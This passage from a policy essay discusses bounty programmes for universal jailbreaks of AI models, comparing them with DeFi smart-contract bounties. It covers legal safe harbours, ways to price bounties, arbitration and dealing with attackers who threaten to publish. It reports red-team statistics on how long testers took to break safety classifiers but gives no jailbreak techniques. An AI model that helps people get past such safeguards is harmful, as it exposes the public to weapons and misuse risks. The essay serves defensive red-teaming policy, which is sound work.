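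They thought it most important that a company not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. Otherwise, a researcher learns whether a company's promise of protection applies only after embarrassing that company. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic's security bounty rules of May 2026 still make its safe harbour depend on the company's "sole determination" of good faith.

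In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who asks a chatbot for weapons instructions to see whether it will refuse is studying safety, which a prosecutor might not regard as security research.

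On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for such work, covering attempts to get past a model's safeguards and tests for other unintended behaviour. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else sues over research it authorised. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. This answers the 2024 proposal's main complaint about legal protection, but HackerOne describes no equivalent protection against losing an account.

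Like the SEAL agreement in DeFi, it binds only those who adopt it, and it can't bind prosecutors. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models would need all five to adopt it. A company's promise also can't make illegal material legal to possess. FLARE-AI refuses reports that involve sexual images of children, real or generated, and directs people to the authorities, because even keeping such an image as evidence can be a crime.

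HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. xAI has a bounty programme on HackerOne and could adopt the AI safe harbour by changing a setting. That would protect the next person who reports a jailbreak from a lawsuit by xAI, but it would not bring jailbreaks within the scope of the bounty or require xAI to answer the email.

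## What carries over from blockchain programmes to jailbreak programmes

Jailbreak programmes can easily copy DeFi's safe harbour, because it is only a promise. Most other features of DeFi bounties work because the money is publicly visible or because a repaired contract stays repaired, and neither is true of jailbreaks.

| | Flaw in a smart contract | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the loss? | Usually, from the contract's balance | Only as a severity level or a guess |
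| Can a finder prove the claim by running it? | Yes, on a private copy | Only that the model answers, not that the answers would work |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly depositors | Mostly people with no connection to the developer |
| Can the defender close the flaw for good? | Usually, if the team can change the contract | The reported version, but variants may survive |
| Can an attacker return what they took? | Yes, and anyone can check | No |
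| Does the defender deposit the payment in advance? | In some programmes, in a public vault | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it does |
| Who settles disputes? | Arbitrators, if the protocol has agreed to them | The developer |

The last two rows describe choices that Anthropic and OpenAI could reverse. The differences in the other rows follow from the nature of jailbreaks, though some are smaller than they look.

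A programme cannot ask a finder to test a weapons recipe, but the finder could safely prove part of the claim by showing that the jailbroken model still performs well. Some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard but harmless science questions. It normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under another. A programme could ask every finder to run a test like this, which anyone could repeat, and pay less for a jailbreak that halves the model's score. Specialists would still have to judge the dangerous answers.

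Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. In its public safety bounty, OpenAI considers paying for flaws outside its listed categories only if discrete steps would fix them, while Anthropic treats the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity rating. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a bounty, because a flaw that takes months to repair gives attackers more time to use it.

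### Four ways to size the bounty

To apply Immunefi's ten per cent rule to a jailbreak, a developer would have to replace funds at risk with expected harm. If a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage and one unreported jailbreak adds a one-in-a-million chance of it, the expected harm is $100,000 and the bounty is $10,000. If the added chance is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is $10 million and the bounty is $1 million. OpenAI's $50,000 bounty would fit the rule if the added chance were one in 200,000, but nobody has the evidence to choose between these probabilities.

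The added chance also depends on how many other jailbreaks there are. Assume an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular one, and the developer blocks every jailbreak reported to it. If only one exists, a report cuts the attacker's chance of having a working jailbreak from 10 per cent to zero. If ten exist, one report cuts it from 65 to 61 per cent. If fifty exist, one report cuts it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

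This method stops giving usable answers for the worst outcomes. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, human extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify a bounty of $800 million. Extinction Bounties, a self-published website, applies economist Robin Hanson's formula for fines to extinction and finds that the formula goes "kaboom" even when the chance is very low.

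Developers have better data on the finder's labour. In the 2026 comparison, the four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's oldest classifiers took an average of 27 hours each. If a skilled tester's time is worth $150 an hour, that is about $4,000 of work per jailbreak. At the same rate, the jailbreak that took 100 hours would cost $15,000.

A bounty that pays only for success also has to cover the time of people who find nothing. Anthropic's public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which comes to $555,000 at $150 an hour, although many entrants were amateurs whose time was worth less. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the production classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. If finding one took 580 hours on average, they would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding none in that time, so about $87,000 is a reasonable lower limit for a bounty on that system.

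The expert time needed to find a jailbreak can change quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the expert time needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, or from $25 to $1,050 at the assumed rate. Davies leads the institute's attack team, which more recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Where specialists can succeed in an afternoon, a developer would do better to hire them by the hour than to offer a large prize.

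A third method is to match the best rival offer. The highest known offer for jailbreaks is OpenAI's $50,000. OpenAI's $172,000 maximum for software flaws and Gray Swan's $300,000 contest also compete for testers' time, but they aren't offers for the same thing. A secret buyer might pay more. If a government paid $1.5 million, the price Crowdfense offers for full control through Chrome, and the seller collected about a third, as Peter Williams did, the bounty would have to be around $500,000. However, there is no evidence that such a buyer exists.

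Finders discount a bounty they may not get, which complicates the reporting inequality. To match a guaranteed $50,000, a developer would have to offer about $56,000 to a finder who thinks the chance of payment is 90 per cent, and about $167,000 to one who thinks it is 30 per cent. Clearer rules that raised a finder's estimate from 30 to 90 per cent could save the developer more than $100,000 on each successful report.

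The last method starts from the developer's own losses. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026. Evans (2026) explains that this is the previous 28 days' revenue multiplied by 13, so the company was taking in about $129 million a day. Willison (2026) trusts the figure because Anthropic gave it when announcing an investment round, and lying to investors would be securities fraud.

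Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, during which Anthropic would have earned $2.3 billion at that rate. Many customers could switch to its other models, so it may have lost only 1 to 5 per cent of this, or $23 million to $116 million. If so, and if an unreported universal jailbreak has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing a similar suspension, a tenth of the expected loss is between $23,000 and $1.2 million. The true loss may have been smaller, since Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models. Fortune (2026) put its second-quarter revenue at $11.5 billion, or $126 million a day, so the suspension caused no obvious drop in revenue, though rapid growth could have hidden one.

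| Basis for the bounty | Low | High | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of expected harm | $10,000 | $1 million | The chance that the jailbreak leads to an attack |
| Labour at $150 an hour | $4,000 | $555,000 | Whether unsuccessful searches count |
| Best rival offer | $50,000 | $500,000 | Whether a secret buyer exists |
| 10% of the expected loss from a suspension | $23,000 | $1.2 million | Sales lost, and the chance of a suspension |

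The highest figure is almost 300 times the lowest. The percentage, the best-known part of the DeFi rule, is one of the less important choices here. Paying 5 per cent instead of 10 halves the bounty, as does halving the hourly rate, but misjudging the chance of an attack could easily change it a hundredfold.

The cost of testers' labour is the best starting point for setting a prize, provided that it includes unsuccessful searches, because developers already estimate testers' hours and can correct the prize after each round. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of success in 100 hours would need a prize of $150,000, three times what OpenAI offers. Expected harm is more useful for deciding whether to offer that prize at all. If the chance of harm is one in a million, the developer would spend $150,000 to avoid $100,000 of expected harm, but if it is one in ten thousand, the same prize would avoid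 $10 million.

The suspension figure shows what a developer can afford, but it is a bad basis for setting a bounty. Amazon's finding led to a shutdown even though it was far from universal, so buying universal jailbreaks would not have prevented that shutdown. A company that pays to avoid a suspension also has a reason to keep the finding from the government, which is close to what Uber did.

Published proposals are no more precise. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 think tank report, suggests up to $10,000 for public contests run by developers, up to $100,000 for trusted testers of private systems, and up to $1 million for an independent programme that rewards people for demonstrating dangerous abilities in AI models. It arrived at the $1 million figure by dividing by ten the $10 million that another researcher had suggested for an alignment research prize. It expected nobody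 to win the top prize and budgeted $500,000 for prizes in total, so a high maximum need not be expensive.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also calls for higher maximum rewards, such as for a jailbreak that takes someone with no expertise through every step of making a weapon. It suggests that developers could write the rewards into their safety policies and raise those rewards as models become more capable. That would make sense under the expected-harm method, because a more capable model does more damage once someone gets past its safeguards.

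### What developers can copy

Published prices for each level of severity would carry over well because they would make payment easier to predict without revealing the questions that testers have to get answered. Anthropic has already found a way to do this. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions, they gave testers the old ones and the grading rubrics, and found that sample questions improved the reports. A developer could also publish short descriptions of reports it had accepted and rejected, with the amounts paid and the dangerous details removed.

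A developer would also have to decide which jailbreaks count as the same technique. Anthropic's security bounty pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause, and a developer could apply that rule to jailbreaks by testing whether the fix for one reported jailbreak also blocks the next one.

Depositing the bounty in advance would help jailbreak programmes less than it helps DeFi. A finder may doubt that a small protocol has $1 million, but a company that takes in $129 million a day can clearly pay $50,000. Testers are more likely to doubt that the company will agree they have earned the bounty. A deposit would therefore be useful mainly if somebody outside the company decided when to release it.

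Adam Gleave suggested to Rethink Priorities another kind of advance commitment. A finder would describe the sort of problem they expected to demonstrate, and the organiser would name a price before the finder did the work. The same procedure could help someone who already has a jailbreak, since they would know the price before handing over the method. But the organiser's staff might be able to work out the method from a detailed description, so the organiser would have to honour the price even if they did.

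Outside arbitration would carry over if the arbitrators could handle dangerous material and had access to the developer's records. When Anthropic said that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5, nobody outside the company could check, but an arbitrator with the logs could have. Cost is an obstacle for smaller claims, since the London chamber's starting fee of £7,500 is about a fifth of OpenAI's top biology reward. Developers might therefore have to pay the fee whenever they lost.

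The best thing to copy from SEAL's agreement is its timing, because Amazon, Anthropic and the White House had no agreed procedure for a serious jailbreak. A developer could promise to confirm or reject a severe report within 24 hours and agree that the finder may go to the government after that. Anthropic's security rules allow three business days just to acknowledge a report, but the White House acted within about a day in June.

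Those rules do give finders one useful protection, since later changes to the policy do not affect flaws they have already disclosed. Rethink Priorities recommends that developers also decide in advance what they will publish, because afterwards they have a reason to keep embarrassing results private. It cites a 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT, whose entries OpenAI had not released.

White-hat rescues have no equivalent in jailbreak programmes. A white hat can keep $5 million from thieves by moving it out of a failing contract, but getting dangerous answers out of a model first doesn't stop a criminal from getting them too.

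### Bargaining with someone who has a jailbreak

Poly Network and Euler could verify that their stolen money had been returned. Someone who has used a jailbreak can't return what they learned, which includes both the technique and the model's output, and nobody can check that they have deleted their notes. Uber had the same problem when it paid hackers $100,000 for a promise to delete stolen data.

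A developer would gain little from an attacker's promise not to use the jailbreak again. It doesn't need the promise if it can block the technique, and otherwise it has to trust someone who has just threatened it. Paying the attacker each month that it sees no sign of the technique would rarely help, because a developer that can recognise the technique can usually block it. Monthly payments also couldn't stop the attacker from using answers they already had.

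An attacker could still have information worth buying. The method is the most valuable part, and the developer can test it as soon as it arrives. A list of the answers the attacker obtained would help the authorities judge the danger. The attacker may also know who else has the technique, and the developer could check part of that account against its own records. Kovacs reported that after Pliny's claims, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content out of the model. A search like that can't find people who have the technique but haven't used it, and the attacker may not know about them either.

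A developer could also pay an attacker to delay publishing a jailbreak. If it needs ten days to build a fix, it could offer to pay on the eleventh day if the attacker has not published. It could see whether the attacker had published the jailbreak, but not whether they had sold it privately.

Any of these payments could reward extortion. Suppose an honest report has a 90 per cent chance of earning $50,000, and a threat has a 20 per cent chance of earning $500,000. On average, the report earns $45,000 and the threat $100,000, before allowing for the risk of prison. A developer can remove that advantage by never paying someone who makes threats more than the published price for an honest report. Anthropic's security rules are stricter: they forbid finders to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and anyone who makes threats loses the safe harbour.

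Developers should find such a rule easier to keep than protocols do. A protocol that refuses to deal with a thief may be giving up $9 million of its users' money, while a developer that refuses gives up only information, which it may get from another finder or from its own logs. The developer would be under more pressure if nobody else could find the attacker's technique, because the technique would then be worth much more than the bounty.

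Euler's $1 million reward for information about its attacker carries over better than its offer to the attacker. A developer could pay anyone who reported that a jailbreak was for sale, and pay the full bounty to a buyer who submitted a working copy. Some people would probably find a jailbreak themselves and pretend to have bought it, but the developer would still receive a jailbreak it could fix.

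### Attackers, time-wasters and people who don't want money

Large prizes could encourage people to learn how to attack AI models, and some of them might later do harm. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Rethink Priorities that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups run their own training. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, but its experience is the best evidence available. Fewer than 1 per cent of the accounts on its platform had ever earned a cash prize, so many of the people who learn to attack models for a large prize would never win anything.

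Even a very small share of bad actors could matter when the risk is mass harm. If a prize trained 1,000 people, and one in 100,000 would ever use the skill to attempt a massacre, the programme would have a 1 per cent chance of training such a person. How much the training would help them depends on the safeguards. A model that an expert can jailbreak in seven hours would hardly delay someone prepared to spend months making a weapon, so the training would add little. It would help more against systems that withstand 1,700 hours of testing, which are also the systems for which developers need the largest prizes. Developers can reduce the risk by giving sample questions, rubrics and feedback only to vetted testers, while still paying anyone who submits a working jailbreak. Rethink Priorities recommends reviewing the programme every year and closing it if the danger becomes too great.

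Large prizes would also attract worthless reports. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought none of the entries had told the company's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the way OpenAI had set up the contest. A jailbreak programme can reject many bad reports by automatically running each one against its test questions before anyone reads it. If 10,000 reports arrived and each took three hours to review at $150 an hour, reading them all would cost $4.5 million. If only 1 per cent passed the automatic test, the cost would fall to $45,000. Some of those 100 reports would pass only because they exploited the grader, as happened in Anthropic's first private test, but reviewers could read that many carefully.

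The last objection is that people who want to kill on a large scale will not give up a jailbreak for $50,000, or even for $1 million. That is almost certainly true, but a bounty could still persuade someone who would otherwise sell them a jailbreak to report it instead, or pay honest people to find the same jailbreak first.

The protection this gives depends on how many jailbreaks there are. If there are fifty and a programme removes five at random, an attacker who holds one has a 10 per cent chance of losing it. A developer can raise that chance by using a few reports to fix a whole class of jailbreaks, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its classifiers. An attacker who can quickly find a replacement will still get through, and a larger bounty would not change that unless the reports also led to stronger safeguards.
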